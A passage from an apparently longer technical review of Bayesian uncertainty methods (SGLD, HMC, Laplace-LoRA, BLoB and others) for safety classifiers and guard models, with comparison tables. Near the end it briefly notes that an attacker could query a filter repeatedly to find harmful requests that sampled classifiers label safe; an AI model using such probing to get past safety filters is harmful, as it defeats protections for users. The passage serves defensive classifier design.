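Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, is much cheaper per step. It estimates the slope from a small random batch of training examples and adds random noise to the ordinary training update:

$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\, \hat{g}(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2h}\, z_k$

Here $h$ is the step size, $z_k$ contains a fresh standard normal draw for each parameter, and $\hat{g}$ estimates $\nabla U$. For a batch of $B$ out of $n$ examples, $\hat{g}$ is the gradient of the batch's summed log loss times $n/B$, plus the gradient of the prior term. The noise keeps the parameters from settling in a local minimum of $U$, and the developer saves a copy of them from time to time as they move.

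Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The samples are only approximate, because SGLD has no accept-or-reject step and random batch selection adds noise that the formula doesn't include. Both errors tend to spread the samples too widely, and both shrink as the step size $h$ gets smaller.

Suppose the posterior of a single weight is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the developer has 2,000 examples in batches of 20. In the simplest case, a step size $h$ of 0.001 makes the variance of the samples about six times too large, mostly because of batch noise. Reducing $h$ to 0.00001 makes the variance only about 5% too large, but the samples then stay strongly correlated for about 1,000 steps, or ten passes through the data. SGLD is therefore most trustworthy when the results stay the same after the developer reduces the step size and runs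 the chain for longer.

### What near-exact sampling found

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to find out what accurate Bayesian averaging does in neural networks of realistic design. They sampled the weights of a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100), and of a text classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. For CIFAR-10, they ran three chains on 512 specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 small steps and about an hour. They kept 720 samples, and the whole process took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for a single ordinary network.

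They compared HMC with a single network, with a deep ensemble (here 50 networks trained separately from different random starts), and with SGLD. The last column shows how often each method chose the same class as HMC on ordinary photographs:

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
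| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

On ordinary photographs, averaging clearly helped, and SGLD gave nearly all of the gain with a tiny fraction of HMC's compute. HMC also had the best accuracy and log loss on the film reviews. The single network had the worst ECE, and the other methods were about equally well calibrated. Many individual HMC samples were overconfident, giving the true class a probability near 0 on some photographs, but other samples gave it one near 1, so the average was reasonable.

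The researchers tested whether low confidence could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. HMC separated the familiar photographs from those of the 100-class set with an AUC of 0.857, against 0.853 for the deep ensemble. On photographs of house numbers, HMC reached 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. These results are good, but a method designed for the purpose reached 0.991 on the house numbers.

HMC did much worse on photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, where it was no more accurate than a single network and about eight points less accurate than SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that an individual HMC sample fits the training data less closely than an ordinary network, and that averaging makes up for this only on familiar inputs. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with heavy noise, one HMC sample was right about 20% of the time and an ordinary network nearly 60%.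 The results may also depend on how the prior treats features that barely vary in training.

These experiments did not involve safety classifiers, and the networks started from random weights, whereas a guard model starts from a trained language model. Still, they undermine the assumption that a more accurate posterior will always cope better with new attacks. The methods that need less compute than HMC also chose a different class from it for roughly one photograph in 12, so good test results from a deep ensemble or SGLD don't show that exact Bayesian averaging would do well too.

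The chains agreed well on predictions, with an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on photographs and 98% on film reviews. They agreed less well on some weights, and the researchers acknowledge that no test can rule out the possibility that every chain missed an important region.

### The cold-posterior effect

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks often predict better if the developer sharpens the posterior by raising it to a power:

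$p_T(\theta|D) \propto \left(p(D|\theta)\, p(\theta)\right)^{1/T}$

A temperature $T$ below 1 gives a cold posterior, which concentrates on the classifiers that fit best. This temperature differs from the one in temperature scaling, which divides the logits of a finished classifier. In the marker example with 20 harmful requests and a uniform prior, the averaged probability of harm is 95.5% at $T = 1$, 97.6% at $T = 0.5$ and 99.5% at $T = 0.1$. The two lower temperatures have the same effect as counting each request 2 or 10 times. This should make predictions worse if the prior and likelihood are right, so where it has improved them, researchers have looked for what is wrong with the prior or likelihood.

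One possible cause is data augmentation, in which developers train on randomly altered copies of each example. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code on the ten-class photographs. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. Altered copies add some information, but the likelihood in these experiments still counted each photograph once, so lowering $T$ may have compensated for the undercount. But augmentation cannot be the only cause. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) describes earlier research that built augmentation into the likelihood and still found the effect.

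A second explanation is that the usual likelihood does not account for how people select training data. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, supposes that several people label each example and that the developer keeps the example only if they all agree. If $K$ independent labellers each choose label $y$ with probability $p$, they all choose it with probability $p^K$. The correct likelihood is therefore the usual one raised to the power $K$, and the resulting posterior resembles one with $T = 1/K$.

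Aitchison tested this on galaxy images that about 50 volunteers had each classified. He trained one network on 2,500 images with high agreement and another on 2,500 random ones. As he lowered the temperature, the error rate fell by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images but by only about 20% on the random ones. In another test, training on about 50 individual labels per photograph instead of one consensus label removed most of the benefit of lowering the temperature.

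Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, simulated labellers and kept only the training examples on which they all agreed. A cold posterior then helped only if the test set was selected in the same way.

They also found the strongest evidence for a third explanation, a poor prior. On the full set of house-number photographs, without augmentation, $T = 1$ was close to the best choice. When they trained on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 photographs, cold posteriors did better, and the advantage grew as the subsets shrank. The likelihood has one factor per example, while the prior is a single factor, so a bad prior matters most when data are scarce. Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the width of the prior made little difference, but they used much more data.

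### What this means for red-team labels

Red-team collections often contain only requests that reviewers labelled the same way. If two reviewers had to agree, Aitchison's argument suggests a $T$ of about 0.5. But a safety classifier also receives ambiguous requests that reviewers would have thrown out, and Noci and colleagues found no benefit from sharpening in that condition. Keeping the ambiguous examples and recording each reviewer's label is better. If two reviewers call a request harmful and one calls it benign, the likelihood is $p^2(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 2/3$ and so doesn't push the classifier towards certainty.

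Synthetic attacks resemble data augmentation, but they usually lead to overcounting rather than undercounting, because the likelihood treats near-copies as independent examples. The earlier correction for 2,000 examples from five strategies raised the likelihood to a power of 0.011, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of about 89 to the likelihood alone. A developer who chose $T$ on a random split would probably get a cold posterior instead.

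The prior probably matters most, because the training sets are small. Developers can check a linear probe's prior before training. Suppose a probe takes 4,096 activations as input, each scaled to a variance of 1. If the prior gives every weight a standard deviation of 1, the logit for a typical request has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, and about 97% of the classifiers drawn from the prior give a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1/64 instead, about 97% give a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Classifiers drawn from the first prior are therefore nearly certain about almost every request before any training.

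### Sampling LoRA weights

LoRA reduces the number of parameters to sample, but computing a slope still requires running the whole language model. With 100 small steps per round, 1,000 HMC samples would take 100,000 passes through the training data, whereas fine-tuning typically takes a few. Researchers therefore use Langevin methods.

The most recent example is Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*. They observed that batch estimates of the slope occasionally have very large errors during LoRA fine-tuning. Their method takes a kind of median of three estimates and uses a fourth only to adjust it by a limited amount. They tested it with 4-billion-parameter models on OpenBookQA, which has 4,957 multiple-choice science questions for training, and on SLAKE, with 1,681 yes-or-no questions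 about medical images. These are small datasets, but neither concerns safety. The sampling methods averaged ten predictions per question:

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | Log loss | ECE | SLAKE accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 91.4% | 0.617 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 1.070 | 10.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 | 3.1% | 89.2% | 0.278 | 3.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.6% | 0.459 | 5.8% | 90.0% | 0.660 | 8.4% |
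| Plain Langevin | 86.7% | 0.370 | 4.5% | 89.9% | 0.289 | 5.9% |
| Their method | 92.1% | 0.264 | 3.0% | 90.6% | 0.254 | 5.1% |

Sampling reduced the log loss by more than half on OpenBookQA and by three quarters on SLAKE. But temperature scaling achieved most of that improvement with one model and had a lower ECE than sampling on SLAKE. Compared with a single model, sampling got about three more questions right out of 500 on OpenBookQA and five more out of 355 on SLAKE. Plain Langevin sampling lost almost five points of accuracy on OpenBookQA, so accuracy depends on the details of the sampler.

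The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, which favours temperature scaling and leaves open which method would do better on unfamiliar inputs. The version that Sahin and colleagues ran on language models replaces the step sizes from their theory with those of a standard training algorithm and adds noise, so their proofs don't guarantee that its samples come from the posterior.

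### Probes and last layers

Near-exact sampling is practical for classifiers with a few thousand parameters on top of a frozen language model. The developer runs the language model once on each training example and stores the activations. With 2,000 examples and 4,097 weights, computing the gradient once takes about 33 million arithmetic operations. Four chains of 2,000 rounds, with 100 small steps per round, would need about 26 trillion operations, which one graphics card can do in minutes. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior of a logistic regression also has only one mode, so the chains can't get stuck in different modes.

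Using the samples also takes little compute. Running a thousand probes takes about 4 million multiplications per request, which is negligible compared with running the language model that produces the activations. The same approach works for a guard model's classification head if the rest of the guard model stays fixed, but sampling all of the guard model's weights would mean running the entire model once per sample.

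Statisticians routinely sample models of this kind. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses NUTS for the output stage of models that predict event counts. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for a small neural classifier, where it produced no divergences and reasonably calibrated probabilities. Sampling can also expose errors in methods that need less computation. In a small model of the share of astronomy papers that used AI assistance, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) found that a bell-curve approximation overestimated the 2025 share by 13 percentage points.

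No published study appears to have sampled the posterior of a safety classifier, whether a probe, a last layer or a guard model fine-tuned with LoRA. The closest research on probes, *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025), fits Bayesian linear regressions to a language model's activations, but it uses them to predict whether the model's answers are correct.

Some safety probes would need changes first. Those in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, far too many to sample with little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe, but trains it with a loss that gives extra weight to the parts of a text where the probe is most confident. That loss is not the negative logarithm of a likelihood for the labels, so a developer would have to choose a likelihood to define a posterior before sampling from it.

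Very small training sets also leave most of the posterior unchanged from the prior. With 2,000 examples and 4,097 weights, at least 2,097 directions in weight space have no effect on the training predictions, and the samples vary in those directions exactly as they would under the prior. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trains probes for 55 categories of harm with ten harmful prompts per category, so the prior would determine nearly all of the posterior. Sampling also can't help if a disguised attack produces the same activations as a harmless request, because every sampled probe then gives both the same probability.

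## Approximations cheap enough for language models

Near-exact sampling is practical for a probe but takes far too much computation for a LoRA adapter. Researchers therefore replace the adapter's posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, that is easy to store and sample from. The methods differ mainly in how they set the width of this distribution. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested most of them under one protocol, so its results deserve the most weight. All the experiments in this section used small datasets, mostly of multiple-choice questions, and none involved safety classifiers.

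### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation starts from a classifier that ordinary training has already produced. In the landscape $U(\theta)$ that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores, the trained weights $\hat\theta$ lie at the bottom of a valley. Near the bottom, a smooth valley is roughly a parabola:

$U(\theta) \approx U(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^T H (\theta - \hat\theta)$

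The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the curvature of $U$ in every direction. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-U}$, so a parabola in $U$ corresponds to a Gaussian posterior with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would make the fit much worse, and wide in directions where the training data hardly constrain the weights.

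The marker that appeared in 20 harmful training requests shows how this works. Let the logit of a marked request be a single weight $w$ with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 10. Then

$U(w) = 20 \ln(1 + e^{-w}) + w^2/200$

which is lowest at $w = 5.83$. A classifier with that weight gives marked requests a 99.7% probability of being harmful. But the valley is nearly flat there, with a curvature of 0.068, so the Gaussian's variance is $1/0.068 = 14.7$. Averaging the probability of harm over this Gaussian gives about 90%.

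The exact average under this prior is 99.5%, so the Laplace approximation can make a classifier much less confident than the prior and the data justify. This happens because the Gaussian is symmetrical and gives a probability of about 6% to negative weights, which would make the marker a sign of a benign request. Twenty harmful examples almost rule that out. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the trained classifier gives 89%, and the Laplace approximation lowers this only to 88%.

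Language models need further approximations. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) trained a rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B. The adapter has about 6 million parameters, so $H$ would have about 36 trillion entries. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of $H$ with a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another. One small matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

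For a LoRA matrix $A$ with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the full block of $H$ would have 1.07 billion entries, while the two factors together have 16.8 million. The frozen weight matrix has about as many, so Yang and colleagues store the larger factor in compressed, low-rank form. They also tried keeping only the diagonal of $H$, which ignores all correlations between weights, but this didn't consistently improve calibration.

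### From an uncertain logit to a probability

A sample from the Gaussian can land where the parabola no longer matches the real network, and the resulting classifier may be poor. Developers therefore usually simplify the network as well, by treating each logit as a linear function of the weights near $\hat\theta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of a request's logit with respect to the weights. The logit then has a Gaussian distribution whose mean $m$ is the trained classifier's own logit and whose variance is

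$v = g^T H^{-1} g$

For two classes, a simple formula approximates the average probability of harm:

$\bar{p} \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\pi$ is 3.14.

| Mean logit | Variance | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.815 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.881 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.119 |
| −2 | 16 | 0.323 |

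The formula is fairly accurate. For a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, the exact average is about 0.820. The formula works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each request. The temperature is 1 when the variance is 0 and 2.7 when the variance is 16.

The formula therefore never moves a prediction across 0.5. A harmful request with a mean logit of −4 stays below 0.5 however large the variance is. Decisions at other thresholds can change. For example, at a threshold of 0.9, a filter blocks a request with a mean logit of 4 if the variance is 0 and allows it if the variance is 16.

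The method can also change the order of requests, and therefore which ones a reviewer sees first. A request with a logit of 4 normally ranks above one with a logit of 2, but it ranks below if its variance is 16 and the other's is 0. A single temperature cannot change the order, because it scales every logit by the same factor.

For a guard model with separate logits for "safe" and "unsafe", we need the variance of their difference. If each logit has variance 10 and their covariance is 9, the difference has variance $10 + 10 - 2 \times 9 = 2$. Ignoring the covariance would give 20. Yang and colleagues found that formulas of this kind for several classes did considerably worse than sampling logits from the Gaussian and averaging the resulting probabilities, possibly because the formulas ignore covariances. Sampling logits takes almost no computation because the language model does not have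 to run again.

### Laplace-LoRA in 2023

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on Llama-2-7B with six question-answering datasets. Winogrande asks which of two options fills a blank in a sentence, ARC, like OpenBookQA, contains multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. In the comparison below, they trained on 80% of each training set and used the other 20% to choose the temperature and the width of the prior. "LoRA" means ordinary fine-tuning:

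| Dataset | Full training set | Accuracy: LoRA | Laplace | ECE: LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Log loss: LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small | 640 | 67.0% | 66.9% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 64.9% | 66.9% | 26.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 85.2% | 85.4% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
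| Winogrande medium | 2,558 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 24.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 77.7% | 78.1% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 85.8% | 85.8% | 7.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest log loss on all six datasets, but temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement on five of them. Much of the gain comes from lower confidence. On the small Winogrande set, a program that was right 67% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.67 would have a log loss of 0.63, which is slightly lower than either method's.

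Laplace-LoRA can work without a validation set. The Gaussian also gives an estimate of $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, and the developer can use the training data alone to choose the prior width that maximizes it. When Yang and colleagues chose the width this way and trained on all 640 Winogrande questions, ECE fell from 31.2% to 2.1%, and log loss from 3.15 to 0.60. This would suit a developer who has too few attack strategies to set any aside for validation. But the estimate assumes that examples are independent, so near-copies of an attack would distort it.

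The researchers also tested the adapters trained on OpenBookQA on harder questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. The ordinary adapter answered 37% to 48% correctly, with an ECE of 34% to 38%. Laplace-LoRA reduced the ECE to between 16% and 26% with about the same accuracy. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes temperature scaling in the same comparison. Its ECE was 16% to 23% on the four subjects, compared with 13% to 24% for a version of Laplace-LoRA whose prior width was set using validation data. On these unfamiliar questions, a single temperature did about as well on average as the Laplace approximation, although its results varied more between training runs.

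### Learning the spread during training

Variational inference makes the width of the distribution part of the training problem. The developer chooses a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$, such as Gaussians, and training looks for the member of the family closest to the posterior. It does this by minimising

$E_q[-\ln p(D|\theta)] + KL(q \,\|\, p(\theta))$

The first term is the expected total log loss when the weights are drawn from $q$, and it favours weights that fit the data with little random variation. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises moving $q$ away from the prior. It measures in nats how far $q$ has moved and is zero when the two are the same.

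BLoB, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, applies this to LoRA's matrix $A$. It gives each entry of $A$ its own Gaussian, with means in a matrix $M$ and standard deviations in a matrix $\Omega$ of the same size, while $B$ stays fixed after training. One sample of the layer's weights is

$W_0 + B(M + \Omega \circ \epsilon)$

where $W_0$ contains the frozen weights, $\epsilon$ contains random draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and rank 8, $\Omega$ adds 32,768 numbers. Each training step uses one sample. At prediction time, the developer typically averages the probabilities from ten samples, each of which requires running the full model. Unlike the two-class Laplace formula, this average can cross 0.5, because each sample is a slightly different network.

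Treating the entries of $A$ as independent saves memory but usually makes the distribution too narrow. If two weights have correlation 0.99 in a Gaussian posterior, the best independent Gaussians each have only about 14% of the true standard deviation.

The KL term can also overwhelm a small dataset. With 160 two-way questions, going from pure guessing to a perfect fit reduces the total log loss by $160 \ln 2 = 111$ nats. If the prior for a weight is a standard normal distribution, learning a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for that weight adds 1.9 nats to the KL term. Learning about 57 weights this precisely would cancel the entire improvement in log loss, and each layer has tens of thousands of weights. Developers can weaken the KL term by multiplying it by a factor $\beta$, but then they need a way to choose $\beta$.

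This may explain a failure that Samplawski and colleagues report. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 160 or 640 Winogrande questions, BLoB answered 50% correctly, no better than guessing, while ordinary LoRA reached 55% and 57%. BLoB's ECE was 2.0% or less, which would look excellent to a developer who didn't check accuracy. The problem disappeared in models with 4 billion or more parameters.

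ScalaBL, a related method, keeps $A$ and $B$ fixed after training and puts random scaling factors between them, one per unit of rank, so each layer needs only eight standard deviations at rank 8. It can fail in the same way. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2,558 questions, it also answered 50% correctly, while ordinary LoRA reached 62%.

Lin and colleagues' Bayesian-LoRA generates both LoRA matrices from random 9-by-9 matrices. A learned transformation can make the Gaussian distribution of the 9-by-9 matrices non-Gaussian. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million and takes about 1.2 times as long to train.

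Lin and colleagues advertise a reduction in ECE of up to 84%, a figure that comes from Llama-2-7B on the small Winogrande set, where ECE fell from 30.8% to 4.9%. Across the six datasets that Yang and colleagues used, the reduction ranged from 40% to 88%. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE of the nine methods on only two of the datasets. On ARC Challenge, for example, its ECE was 9.2%, compared with 4.6% for temperature scaling. But it had the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets, with gains of up to four points over ordinary LoRA.

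The log loss on the small Winogrande set is less encouraging. It was 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 from always giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling scored 0.68 and BLoB 0.63. A low ECE with a high log loss suggests that the model still made a few extremely confident mistakes.

A simpler cause, label smoothing, may also explain part of the improvement. Lin and colleagues trained with it, replacing labels of 1 and 0 with softer targets. With their setting of 0.1, the targets in a two-class problem become 0.95 and 0.05, so the best logit for a perfectly separating marker is 2.9 instead of infinity. Most of the baseline figures in their comparison are identical to those Yang and colleagues published, so those baselines were probably trained without label smoothing.

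### Dropout, last layers and finished adapters

Dropout is a standard technique that randomly switches off some of a network's connections at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at prediction time and averages several passes, each with different connections off. This can be interpreted as a form of variational inference and requires no extra parameters. But the developer sets the dropout rate in advance, commonly at 10%, and it doesn't adjust to the number of training examples. The gain on small datasets was slight in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, where Monte Carlo dropout reduced ECE on the small Winogrande set from 30.8% to 29.5%.

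A Bayesian last layer treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain, so the language model runs only once per request, as it does with sampled probes. The Laplace approximation is especially simple for a linear probe because the logit is already linear in the weights, so linearising it introduces no error. With 4,097 weights, the full covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries, few enough to store without Kronecker factors. The logit's variance grows for activations in directions the training data did not cover, and distance-aware layers develop this property further.

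A last-layer method ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers of a guard model that has LoRA adapters throughout. Yang and colleagues tried a version of Laplace-LoRA that covers only the adapter weights in the output layer. When they chose the prior width from the training data, this version barely helped on three of the six datasets. On the engineering questions, its ECE was 39.7%, slightly worse than the ordinary adapter's 38.4%. When they chose the prior width from validation data, it did about as well as full Laplace-LoRA on the six original datasets.

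Some developers will already have a finished adapter and won't want to train it again. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, add random noise to such an adapter without computing any gradients. They first rewrite the pair $B$ and $A$ so that the columns of $B$ are perpendicular, which leaves their product unchanged. They then add noise to each row of $A$, with a standard deviation of

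$\sigma_q / d_i$

where $d_i$ is the length of the matching column of $B$. A longer column amplifies the noise more, so dividing by its length equalises the effect. Only the scale $\sigma_q$ remains to be chosen. A search of up to five rounds, using 500 training examples, looks for the largest value that changes the log loss on them by no more than 0.3%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, adding noise reduced the ECE of ordinary adapters from 16.4% to 11.6% on ARC Challenge and from 9.8% to 7.2% on OpenBookQA. BLoB's ECE was lower, at 5.4% and 2.9%. Noise helped more on unfamiliar material, reducing the ECE of adapters trained on OpenBookQA from 32.5% to 14.6% on college chemistry questions.

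Checking the noise on training examples is a problem if the classifier has overfitted them. Suppose marked requests have a logit of 10, as in the earlier one-weight example, when the right probability is 0.9. Averaging over the noise would give 0.9 if the logit had a variance of about 50, but a 0.3% increase in training loss allows a variance of only about 0.006. Logits for requests unlike the training examples can vary more, because the search doesn't test them. Shi and colleagues note that an overfitted adapter can take a larger tolerance, but choosing it well would require data the adapter has not fitted.

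### The methods under one protocol

Samplawski and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same number of training steps for every method and averaging each result over four runs. Sampling methods used ten samples. Winogrande comes in several sizes with a shared test set, which made it possible to vary the amount of training data. These are the ECEs for the 4-billion-parameter model:

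| Method | 160 questions | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 29.4% | 26.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 13.6% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.0% | 27.0% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 14.0% | 13.6% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| BLoB | 13.4% | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| ScalaBL | 17.5% | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Training-free noise | 23.4% | 22.0% | 12.7% | 5.1% |

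Most of the Bayesian methods helped a lot when data were scarce, but their advantage shrank as the training set grew. With 10,234 training questions, they could even reduce accuracy. ScalaBL's accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 80.7% for ordinary LoRA. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful when the base model contains little information about the task and fine-tuning data are scarce.

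The runs also differed in how often they repeated the data, however. Each run processed 20,000 examples, which is 125 passes through the smallest training set but two through the largest. Some of the overconfidence on small sets must come from this repetition, and early stopping might have removed part of it. Yang and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA still improved calibration at the training step with the best test accuracy, which suggests that it would still help when combined with early stopping.

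Temperature scaling used a validation set of 30,164 questions, an advantage a red-team developer wouldn't have. Even so, it slightly increased the ECE with the largest training set, perhaps because the validation questions differ somewhat from the test questions.

With only 160 training questions, no method gave very informative probabilities. Ordinary LoRA was right 68.5% of the time. A model with that accuracy that always reported a confidence of 0.685 would have a log loss of 0.62, which is better than the 0.65 of Laplace-LoRA, the best method in the comparison.

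On tasks the base model already handled well, the Bayesian methods had little advantage over temperature scaling. On OpenBookQA, with the 8-billion-parameter model, BLoB and temperature scaling both had an ECE of 3.3%, and their log losses were 0.217 and 0.221, respectively. Samplawski and colleagues argue that earlier studies relied too heavily on such tasks. Fine-tuning the same model on ARC Challenge raised its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so there was little for any method to learn.

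Laplace-LoRA did much worse here than in the 2023 study. On ARC Challenge with the 8-billion-parameter model, its ECE was 42.9%, compared with 7.9% for ordinary LoRA, and its accuracy was 87.9%. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was 12.1%, so the model must have been far too unsure of correct answers. The reason is unclear, although the marker example shows that a Gaussian centered at the trained weights can make a model underconfident. On Winogrande, which has two possible answers, the accuracy of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with Laplace-LoRA was within half a point of their accuracy with ordinary LoRA, as the two-class formula implies.

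Two further experiments tested whether the uncertainty was useful. In one, the researchers added increasing noise to medical images and measured the model's confidence in its wrong answers. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA remained confident, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and training-free noise were much less confident. Temperature scaling again did about as well as these four methods.

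In the other experiment, each method started with ten labelled examples and, after each round of training, selected ten more to be labelled from 1,000 random candidates. The Bayesian methods selected the candidates with the most epistemic uncertainty. On a task of matching a plotted curve to its equation, all of them except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower log loss than the methods without samples. This is the most promising result for red-teaming, where expert labels are scarce, but red-teaming candidates would include many near-copies of the same attacks.

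### What each method costs

The accuracy, ECE and log loss below come from Samplawski and colleagues' test of the 4-billion-parameter model with 640 Winogrande questions. The training times come mainly from Lin and colleagues, who measured them on Llama-2-7B. A pass is one full run of the language model.

| Method | Extra training | Extra memory | Work per request | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
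| Ordinary LoRA | None | None | 1 pass | 71.1% | 26.8% | 2.79 |
| Temperature scaling | Fitting one number on validation data | None | 1 pass | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None in principle | None | 10 passes | 70.9% | 27.0% | 2.77 |
| Laplace-LoRA | About 12% | Little in training, a lot in use | 1 pass plus gradients, about 4.4 times the time | 71.2% | 13.6% | 0.62 |
| Laplace, last layer only | About 5% | Little | About 1.9 times the time | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
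| BLoB | About 11% | One number per entry of $A$ | 10 passes | 72.7% | 9.9% | 0.59 |
| ScalaBL | Learned during fine-tuning | Eight standard deviations per layer | 10 passes | 71.6% | 11.0% | 0.62 |
| Training-free noise | A search taking 0.2 to 3.6 times as long as fine-tuning | One noise scale | 10 passes | 71.2% | 22.0% | 1.63 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | About 23% | 0.42 million parameters | About 2.8 times the time for 4 samples | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

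BLoB had the best accuracy, ECE and log loss in this test, and beat an ensemble of ten separately trained adapters on all three. But a guard model screens every request, so running it ten times for each request would multiply its main operating cost by about ten. Running the samples one after another keeps memory use at the level of a single model but makes the user wait longer.

Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated passes but needs gradients for every request, and its memory use grows quickly with model size. The search for the training-free noise scale takes the most time relative to fine-tuning when the dataset is small. With 640 questions, Shi and colleagues needed 1,203 seconds for the search and 338 seconds for fine-tuning. Larger batches reduced the search to 446 seconds.

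### How far these tasks are from screening requests

The main results come from random splits, which can hide a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. The tests on law or chemistry questions cover new subject matter, but nobody chose those questions to mislead the model.

The answers are also roughly balanced in most of these datasets, while nearly all real requests are benign. This difference matters because averaging raises low probabilities as well as lowering high ones. A benign request with a logit of −7 is assigned a 0.09% probability of being harmful. If the logit has a variance of 16, averaging raises that probability to 7%, and a filter with a threshold of 1% would block the request. If the classifier is uncertain about many unusual but harmless requests, a Bayesian method could produce many false alarms that a balanced test would not reveal.

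Most questions in these datasets have one agreed answer, while reviewers often disagree about whether a request is harmful. The training questions are also mostly distinct, whereas a red-team dataset may contain hundreds of attacks made from one template.

None of these studies included an adversary. An attacker who can query a filter repeatedly can search for harmful requests that nearly all of its sampled classifiers label safe. Such requests may be easy to find, because the samples cluster around one trained adapter and probably share its shortcuts. Separately trained adapters are more likely to differ.

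The closest test to a disguised attack is a logic puzzle in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, in which the model must determine whether a circuit outputs true or false. The paper presents the same kind of problem either as a diagram made of text characters or as a logical formula. With every method tested, adapters trained on diagrams did well on formulas, but those trained on formulas did badly on diagrams.

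## Ensembles and why the members must differ

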